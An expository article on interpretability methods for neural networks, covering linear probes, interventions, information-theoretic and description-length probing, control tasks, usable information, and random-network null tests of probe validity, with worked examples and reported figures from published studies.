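# Measuring and Explaining Representations in Neural Networks

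## What is the difference between measuring a representation and explaining it?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns representations, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that correspond to something else, such as the grammar of a sentence or the breed of a dog in a photograph. Engineers design a network's training procedure but not these patterns, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. Measuring a representation means establishing that such a pattern exists and describing it. Explaining it also requires showing what the network's later computation does with the pattern, or how training produced it.

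### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for an input is an activation, and each number in it is the output of one neuron. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer.

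Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step roughly as

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output,

where the attention part moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each token's list separately. The running total goes by the name of residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point to a convenience of this design: researchers can break the final output down into what each component contributed. It also has an awkward side. Whatever one layer adds can stay in the total for many layers, whether or not any later layer makes use of it.

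A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a classifier that sorts product reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended" has a layer of only three neurons. A favourable review produces the activation (2, 1, 5) and a hostile one (−1, −3, 1). A direction in this space can be written as an arrow of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation's projection is how far it lies along that direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The favourable review's projection is 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×5 = 2, and the hostile review's is −3. If nearly all favourable reviews had projections above zero and nearly all hostile ones below, researchers would call this a sentiment direction.

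This direction mixes the first neuron with the second, so no single neuron matches it, which is typical. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which led many researchers to look for directions instead. Some concepts need more than one direction. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a given set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two that don't lie on the same line give a plane. In some language models, the months of the year form a circle, which takes a plane to represent.

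### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier (or a regression, if the property isn't a category) that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a frozen network's activations. For the review classifier, they would label a few thousand reviews as favourable or hostile, run them through the network, record the activations at one layer, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the unseen labels better than a stated baseline, such as guessing, the property is decodable from that layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without influencing the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues for "encoding probes", which instead predict the activations from the property. Neuroscientists have long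 used this approach to study brains.

An intervention is a change that researchers make to activations or weights during a run to see the effect on later layers or the output. It is informative only because it disturbs the computation, whereas a measurement should leave the computation unchanged. Ablation removes something. For example, subtracting the part of the favourable review's activation that lies along the sentiment direction gives (2, 1, 5) − 2×(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose projection on that direction is zero. Patching puts in a value from another run. If the favourable review is given the hostile review's value of −3 along the sentiment direction, its activation becomes (−1, −3, 5), which keeps its original 5 in third place. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the verdict switches to "not recommended".

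### Three questions about one finding

Suppose someone reports a sentiment direction in a review classifier of realistic size. We can ask whether the classifier represents sentiment along that direction, what the direction does in the computation, and why training produced it. These are separate questions, and we can answer any one of them and know almost nothing about the other two.

Suppose a probe on the sixth layer labels 94% of unseen reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Sentiment can be decoded from that layer, but nobody has yet intervened to test whether the network uses it. The network's verdict might rest on something else, perhaps words about refunds and returns, while the sentiment direction is left over in the residual stream from earlier processing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this gap to how probes are trained. Researchers train the network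 on its own task, then train the probe separately. This second step doesn't involve the original task, so the probe's score describes only the activations and the probe.

A different researcher might skip the probe and follow the weights from the sixth layer to the output. She finds a component that takes the value along some direction, doubles it and adds it to the score for "recommended". To check, she raises the value by 1 and sees the score rise by 2. She now knows how the direction affects the score, but not whether it has anything to do with sentiment, because the value might rise with the length of the review or the number of exclamation marks. She also doesn't know why training produced a component that doubles the value.

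Or imagine a team that trains hundreds of small networks on reviews with star ratings. A sentiment direction forms early in every one, and when the team shuffles the stars at random it never forms. With some further work on how the training error falls, they may be able to account for why such data push a network towards such a direction. They have still not opened the large classifier. Whether it contains the direction, and whether its later layers depend on it, they cannot tell. (Strictly, what they can explain at that point is a tendency of this kind of training. Nobody can explain the origin of a direction in a particular network before knowing that it exists.)

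Researchers most easily overlook the question of why training produces the representation a probe finds. Alain and Bengio fitted probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the share of images the probes got wrong fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, shrinking at almost every step. They found this regularity surprising because the training objective is applied at the last layer and doesn't require it of the layers in between. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that results with linear probes have remained largely descriptive and don't explain why such simple readouts succeed in deep nonlinear models. It proposes an explanation based on constraints in the architecture. The question can even rest on a false premise, because training doesn't produce everything a probe finds. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits,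 Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, before any training, already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Finding out what a property does in the computation also takes more than one step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that the computation uses from the causal role of the component involved, which is the particular operation it performs. If patching the sentiment direction flips the verdict, the network uses that direction. But the flip would look the same whether the direction counted directly as evidence for "recommended" or controlled how much weight a later layer gave to complaints.

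### What carries a representation and what it is about

The phrase "sentiment direction" combines a direction in the sixth layer with the feelings of the person who wrote the review, though the two need not go together. Philosophers call what does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers because the word "feature", which they use often, blurs it. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes things in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers.

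A probe alone does not establish what a representation represents. The experimenter chooses a label, such as positive sentiment, and the probe finds a pattern of activity in the network that correlates with it. In most reviews, positive feelings and positive words occur together, so a direction that tracks only the words would pass the same test. Sarcastic reviews, in which positive words express negative feelings, might separate the two.

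According to *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, philosophers broadly agree that an internal state must meet two conditions to count as a representation. It must be causally related to states of the world, and natural selection must have given it the function of carrying information about them. Current AI systems fit these conditions poorly. They receive texts and photographs that people made, so their internal states might represent human representations rather than the world, and it is an open question whether training can stand in for natural selection. Researchers can still fit probes, but "the network represents sentiment" is a stronger claim than "sentiment is decodable from the network".

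A commenter on the essay about vehicles and contents thought the subtler confusion was between features that researchers identify by their local statistical properties and those they identify by their effect on the whole computation. This distinction is close to the one between measuring a representation and explaining it.

### What falls under measurement, and what under explanation

Decodability is the most common kind of measurement. Another is geometry, the way activations are arranged in their space, such as which inputs lie close together and whether they form clusters or a curve. Researchers were studying geometry before modern deep learning. In 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman plotted how the internal state of a small recurrent network moved as it processed a sentence word by word. Researchers also measure similarity between models by giving two networks the same inputs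 and checking whether both arrange them alike, allowing for rotation. None of these measurements changes the network's computation.

Explanations come in two kinds. A mechanistic explanation accounts for how the trained network's parts produce a behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen: a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. For the review classifier, a mechanistic explanation would identify the components that write the sentiment direction and those that read it, what each does with the value, and how their order and connections lead to a verdict. A formation explanation identifies what in the training data and the training procedure gave the network the property.

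### How probing spread

Probing began in computational linguistics, out of frustration with opaque models. Neural translation systems, unlike older ones, had no grammar explicitly built in, so linguists wanted to know how much they had learned anyway. Belinkov names two 2015 papers, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first to use probing. Both used classifiers trained on word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words, to predict grammatical or semantic properties. A year later, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied the idea to the internal states of a neural translation system, and several groups soon did the same with representations of whole sentences. Alain and Bengio independently developed the same idea for image classifiers. It was unclear from the start what a good score meant. Some researchers took it as a sign of a representation's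 quality, others as a sign that information was easy to extract, and Belinkov notes that some took it as evidence of how the network does its task.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image classifiers, to distinguish the analysis of a network's internal circuits from methods that only highlight important pixels. His group turned to language models in 2021. A new community formed around this work, largely outside academic linguistics and often out of concern about the dangers of AI. It adopted probes and much else that linguists already had. The linguists noticed, and in 2023 the researcher Jacob Andreas remarked drily on the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists probing among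 the field's techniques, with the warning that its results show correlation and not causation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that authors now often classify probing as a mechanistic method.

### Where the boundary lies is in dispute

The merger left the word "mechanistic" with several meanings. In the narrow technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, it covers only research that uncovers causal steps between input and output. In the broad technical sense, it covers any description of a network's internals, including probe results. Some researchers have asked for a complete causal path from input to output, which is stricter than either sense.

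Researchers disagree about what suffices for an explanation, as well as about the word. Many treat causal tests as the deciding evidence. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, proposes to ground the whole field in causal mediation analysis, the study of how a cause produces its effect through something in between. Hu and colleagues consider such tests insufficient, because a representation's effect on the output does not establish its causal role. Others see little left to explain once a reading of the network's internals predicts what it will do on new inputs. Barez and colleagues take an intermediate position. By their definition, probing alone is not mechanistic interpretability, but they consider a probe adequate when the aim is only to detect something, such as signs of deception. They call for mechanistic analysis when a claim has to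 hold beyond the inputs researchers have tested.

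## What does a successful probe measure?

If a probe labels 94% of unseen reviews correctly, the layer contains information about sentiment, but so did the raw text before the network processed it. Researchers worked on this problem mostly between 2019 and 2021. Many came to treat a probe's score as a measure of how easily a classifier can extract the information, though they disagreed about how to measure ease and how powerful a probe should be.

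### What the score depends on

In Belinkov's notation for a probing experiment, the network f computes an activation h for an input x, and z is the label to predict, such as the part of speech of a word. The probe g learns from pairs (h, z), and the result is its accuracy on held-out pairs.

The result depends on the probe, the network and the data used to train each. A probe can be linear or have hidden layers, and its dataset can be large or small and favour some kinds of sentence over others. Belinkov notes that few people have studied how the probing dataset affects results. Published networks usually differ in both training data and design, so when one scores higher than another, it is hard to know which difference is responsible. Probing also requires choosing the property z in advance and having a dataset annotated with it, which has often restricted the work to English.

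A probe's score is hard to judge by itself. Belinkov asks whether 87.8 would be high or low. Researchers set a floor by calculating the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or by training the same probe on something simpler, such as fixed word embeddings or the activations of a network with random weights. For a ceiling, they use human performance or the score of a model trained to predict z directly from x.

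John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* separates the hypothesis researchers care about from the one they can test. For example, they would like to know whether a network has developed a notion of nouns and verbs and encodes it to do its own task better. They can test whether a specified family of functions, after specified training on a specified dataset, can use features of the activations to predict the label on held-out examples better than a baseline.

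### Probing as an estimate of information

One can also treat a probe as an instrument for estimating information. The entropy H(z) is the average uncertainty about a label, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(z|h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z|h).

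Nobody can calculate H(z|h) directly for a real network, but a probe can give an upper bound on it. Most probes output a probability for each label. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In expectation, the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(z|h), so subtracting it from H(z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between z and h.

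In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used probes to estimate how much information about parts of speech is in the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In their English data, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. So the activations contained at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags.

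If the goal is to estimate mutual information, a better probe always gives a tighter bound, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that one should use the best probe available, although many researchers preferred simple ones. They also dismissed the worry that a powerful probe might "just learn the task" instead of finding structure in the activations, arguing that there is no difference between the two in terms of information.

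### Processing cannot add information

The same framework leads to an awkward result. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, applying a function to a variable can preserve or destroy its information about something else, but never increase it. A layer's activations are a function of the input, so

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x).

No layer contains more information about sentiment, or grammar, or anything else than the text did. Pimentel and colleagues go a step further. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, then one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, and the two quantities are equal. They consider this assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible activations. (A single token's activation can gain information, since attention brings it in from other tokens. The sentence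 as a whole can't.)

Neuroscientists had met the same difficulty, which Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) call "decoding from the retina" in *Probing artificial neural networks*. A powerful enough classifier could identify objects from retinal activity, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. Similarly, Hewitt's post points out that a camera doesn't learn to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its photographs.

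Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the network. They suggested that researchers instead study how easily a probe can extract information, but left it to others to define what counts as easy.

Their own experiment shows why this was needed. They compared BERT with fastText word embeddings, which ignore context. Under their assumption, BERT's activation for a token determines which word it is, and the word determines its fastText embedding, so BERT cannot contain less information than fastText. Yet their estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages they tested. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from finite data. The experiment was designed to measure how much information was present,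 but it also partly measured how easy that information was to extract.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

A small example shows the difference between the presence of information and access to it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b, each of which is either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Let z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The values of a and b determine z, so the layer contains the full one bit of information about z.

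A linear classifier predicts 1 whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero, for some choice of the three constants. To be right about (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To be right about (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. Both can't hold, so no linear classifier gets more than three cases right. A network with two hidden units, u and v, gets all four:

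| (a, b) | z | Linear rule: 1 if a + b > 0.5 | u = max(0, a + b) | v = max(0, a + b − 1) | Output: u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that the next layer of the network computes u − 2v and passes it on as a third number alongside a and b. The amount of information about z has not changed, but a linear probe on the new layer gets all four cases right by reading off the third number, so its accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. This increase reflects the network's computation of u − 2v. A probe with two hidden units would not have shown the increase, because it would have scored 100% at both layers.

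### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also do well by memorising. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its activation could learn each word's usual tag and score well even if the activations encode very little grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity by giving the probe a second task with arbitrary labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be labeled an adverb. No language model could have learned these tags beforehand, so the probe had to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

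They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that has two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. The text came from the Penn Treebank, which uses 45 tags. On ELMo's first layer, they obtained these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
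| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large multilayer probes could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so their high scores are weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and made memorising random ones much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way of limiting a probe, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal of the random tags.

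Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to re-examine a finding from several studies that part of speech was easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Their own linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it. Hewitt notes in his post that this doesn't confirm the explanation.

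Pimentel and colleagues objected to any penalty for memorisation, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. They also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which hardly resembles language. In a real corpus, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. They instead proposed control functions, which keep the labels and degrade the activations, for instance by replacing each activation with a fixed embedding of its word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two kinds of control are equivalent, provided that the control is random.

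Another objection is that the probe may not be solely responsible for success on a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tried a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the best. I think the problem is that random tags depend on the word's identity, which some activations encode more clearly than others.

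A probe might work out a word's grammatical role from information about the surrounding words in its activation, without the network having encoded any grammar. Control tasks can't rule this out, because their random tags ignore the context. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict a token's neighbours from that token's activation alone. From BERT's third layer, a probe named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. The best accuracy for the previous word was 51.2%. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that probe results support claims about how easy a task is to learn from the activations, but no stronger claims about linguistic structure.

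### Measuring effort by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure directly how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, she can use its predictions to compress them. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Bob needs the probe too, so the total also includes the bits needed to communicate it. The total is small when the relation between activations and labels is regular.

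They calculate the total in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the compressed labels, and she uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. In the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train an identical probe on them. Alice uses this probe to compress the next portion, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this with portions that roughly double in size. The message is short if the probe can learn from few examples.

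Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe of two hidden layers, the kind with low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embeddings:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
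| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the first layer, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differed by less than six points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, yet the code for the real tags was still much shorter. The variational code showed the same pattern. The results were also stable across ten probe sizes and shapes, so researchers didn't have to search for a setting that revealed the difference.

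The figures are also relevant to the objection to control tasks. The probe is the same in every row, but its accuracy on random tags falls from 96.3% to 89.4% at higher layers, so how well a probe memorises the tags depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

But description length has a weakness too. An experiment by Kunz and Kuhlmann suggests that how fast a probe learns can depend on trivial details. They took ELMo's word embeddings, which have 512 numbers, and joined each one to a copy of itself to match the 1,024 numbers of the layers above. This added no information. But with up to about 2,000 training examples, the doubled embeddings beat the first layer at predicting grammatical relations, which the original embeddings had never done. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't calculate codelengths, but description length rewards fast learning, so it would presumably be affected too.

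### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) approaches the problem through the definition of information. An army's encrypted messages have high mutual information with its plans, but an opponent who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set of functions, V, that the receiver is able to apply. In the notation of this section, H_V(z|h) is the cross-entropy of the best predictor in V that sees h, and H_V(z) is that of the best predictor in V that doesn't. The usable information is

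I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|h).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is what a linear probe estimates.

In the exclusive-or example, a standard linear probe, which converts its weighted sum into a probability, does best by predicting 50% in every case. Any confidence that reduces the loss on three cases increases it by at least as much on the fourth. One full bit of uncertainty remains, so the linearly usable information about z is zero. (A linear rule can still be right in three of the four cases, so accuracy can be above chance even when the linearly usable information is zero.) If V also includes networks with two hidden units, the usable information is one bit. After the next layer adds its third number, the usable information is one bit for linear probes as well. Unlike mutual information, usable information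 can increase as a network processes its input.

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt proposes that a system knows what it makes easier to predict. A system that assigned every sentence a unique serial number would preserve all the information in the text but know nothing, because the numbers are no easier to work with than the sentences. Hewitt accepts that, on this account, what a network knows depends partly on the methods available for extracting it. He is interested in what other systems could build on the network's activations, and says he isn't claiming that the network uses this knowledge in its own predictions.

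### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a probe's score to see what the network has added. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) noticed that this can give the wrong answer when the baseline and the activations contain different parts of the information.

Hewitt illustrates this with a four-word sentence in which "record" occurs twice, once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline that sees each word without its context gives both occurrences the same tag and gets 75% of the words right. If a network's activations encode part of speech only where a word departs from its usual tag, a probe on them gets 25%. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's gives −50 points, even though the network has encoded exactly the part-of-speech information that requires context.

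Conditional probing gives the second probe both the baseline and the activations. In the example, this probe gets 100%, which is 25 points more than the baseline alone. In general, the method estimates the usable information about z that h contains beyond what the baseline B provides, written I_V(h → z | B). With probes of unlimited capacity, conditional probing would be unnecessary, because the activations would already contain everything in the baseline and subtraction would give the same answer.

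Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the question about ELMo, with linear probes and the word embeddings as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of usable information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So the first layer does make part of speech slightly more accessible, but about half of its apparent lead came from information about individual words. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor to BERT, the information that requires context persisted into much deeper layers than earlier results had suggested. Conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for names of people and places.

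### How powerful should a probe be?

All of these measures still require a choice of probe. The best argument for a linear probe is that it takes a weighted sum of the activations, which is also the first step a neuron in a later layer performs on its inputs. If a linear probe can read a property, a later layer could read it in a single step. Ivanova and colleagues report that many neuroscientists use only linear probes for this reason. They also argue that a simple relation is a more interesting discovery. A large classifier is likely to find some boundary between nouns and verbs, but it is surprising when a flat boundary separates them in the activations of a highly nonlinear network.

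A linear probe may miss properties that the network can read, because most transformations between layers of a language model are nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. One such property is the exclusive-or, which two hidden units are enough to recover. There are signs of this in real models too. Hewitt and Liang also tested how well probes could identify the word on which another word depends grammatically. After tuning for selectivity, their best multilayer probe scored 92.8% and the nearest equivalent of a linear probe scored 91.0%. From this gap, they suggested that some information about sentence structure is accessible only to nonlinear probes. When a linear probe fails, the property may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the next layer can read.

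Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe should depend on the purpose of the study. Researchers testing whether brain recordings can predict a clinical disorder have no reason to limit the classifier's complexity. Those testing whether a property would be easy for a later layer to extract need a probe that imitates that layer, and should explain why the imitation is good. In a study of how activations are organised, the form of the probe is the hypothesis. Belinkov describes a further option, from another 2020 paper by Pimentel and other colleagues, which is to report accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex.

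This seems to me the right way to settle most of the dispute. Restricting the probe assumes something about who or what will read the activations, so a linear probe should have no special status until someone has defended that assumption for the network being studied. Finding out whether the network reads the property at all requires an intervention.

### Current practice

ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa are small and old by present standards, so the scores above are of historical interest, but the methods are still in use. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. They say high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the property, but Kunz and Kuhlmann's results don't support that strong a conclusion. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags much as Hewitt and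 Liang did. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends usable information to comparisons between models.

Some recent work uses probes that have little capacity to memorise. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the probe is a difference in means: the average activation for one set of prompts minus the average for a contrasting set. The paper then applies this direction to different data without further training. Such a probe can sensibly be compared with random directions as well as random labels, and the paper uses both controls. It judges each result against the spread of the control's scores, because the two controls differ more in their spread than in their average. The paper says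 its own subfield lacks the discipline of checking results this way.

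## How can a repeatable measurement still be wrong about the model?

Suppose several laboratories fit a sentiment probe to the same layer of a review classifier, each with its own sample of reviews, and all get about 94% accuracy. The result is reliable because it is consistent across samples. But if hostile reviews are longer than favourable ones in every sample, the probes may all be measuring length instead of sentiment. They would then have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept in its name. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in 1955 for psychological tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly.

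Repeating a measurement can't reveal an error that every repetition shares. To find such an error, researchers need a case where they already know what a valid instrument should show.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis separately tests thousands of small volumes of the brain, so some tests will succeed by chance. Many researchers were not correcting for this, and Bennett's team used the salmon to demonstrate the problem.

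*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. It defines a dead salmon as a complete analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. To produce one, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation at each layer. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, although the network was untrained. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

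The authors deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove the correlations. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because random weights scramble a text without erasing it. "Awful" and "wonderful" therefore still produce different activations, and the probe can learn from its labels which is which.

Some interpretability methods can produce plausible results even when a network's weights are random. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classification, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, find interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights.

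### Testing against random networks

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to compare each finding with computational nulls, which are networks known to lack the mechanism and analysed in the same way. For a probe, one makes B copies of the network with random weights, trains the same probe on each, and counts the copies on which it scores at least as well as on the trained network. If that count is c, the p-value is

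p = (1 + c) / (B + 1).

If 3 out of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches it.

This test compared the trained BERT with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. On the sentiment task, which used 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On the parts-of-speech task, only the middle layers were.

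On the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The authors randomised only the transformer layers and kept the trained word embeddings. The probe accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. It did slightly better with the trained layers than with the embeddings, and by the last layers it did clearly better than with the random network. Most of the geographic information the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings.

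The paper points out that much of the information about parts of speech is available in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add to that information, so it doesn't show that BERT's other layers contain no grammar.

The choice of null therefore determines what the test can show. The paper also suggests shuffled labels, partly trained versions of the network and random rotations of a layer's activations. A rotation would be useless for testing a standard linear probe, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match and give the same score. It would be a good test of a claim about single neurons, because rotation mixes the neurons together.

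### Four kinds of failure

In its current version, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that people often lump together as fragility:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction | The salmon's emotional brain regions |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted form fits well | A linear probe for exclusive-or |
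| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two probes with the same accuracy that track different things |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | Decodability presented as proof that the network computes the concept |

The analysis of the random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch between quantity and claim. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and computational nulls catch many of the mismatches. The authors consider non-identifiability the deeper problem, since collecting more of the same data doesn't help to choose between explanations that fit it equally well. (It affects causal methods too, where several circuits can account for one behaviour.)

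Repeating a measurement with new samples and seeds mainly guards against estimation error, so a measurement repeated many times can still be exposed to the other three failures.

### A service probe that responds to the food

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example of two equally accurate probes that measure different things. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe computes T and the other computes T + 0.5N. The second probe gives at least 1 to every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 to every review that criticises it, so both probes separate the reviews perfectly by service. But if someone changes only the sentence about the food, from criticism to praise, the second probe's score rises by 0.5, half as much as it would if they made the same change to the service.

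To see how often this happens, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes per setting on each of two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in layer, fitting method and strength of regularisation. In the training data, the target and an irrelevant feature agreed 90% of the time. Klein then edited test texts to change only the irrelevant feature, and used two language models to discard edits that seemed to change anything else important. The table shows how far the edits moved the probes' scores, as a fraction of the gap between the two target classes. It covers only probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one.

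| What the probe should measure | What the edit changed | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service (restaurant reviews) | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse (biographies) | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion (Amazon reviews) | Use of "I", "we" or "my" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion (Amazon reviews) | Use of "not", "never" and similar words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

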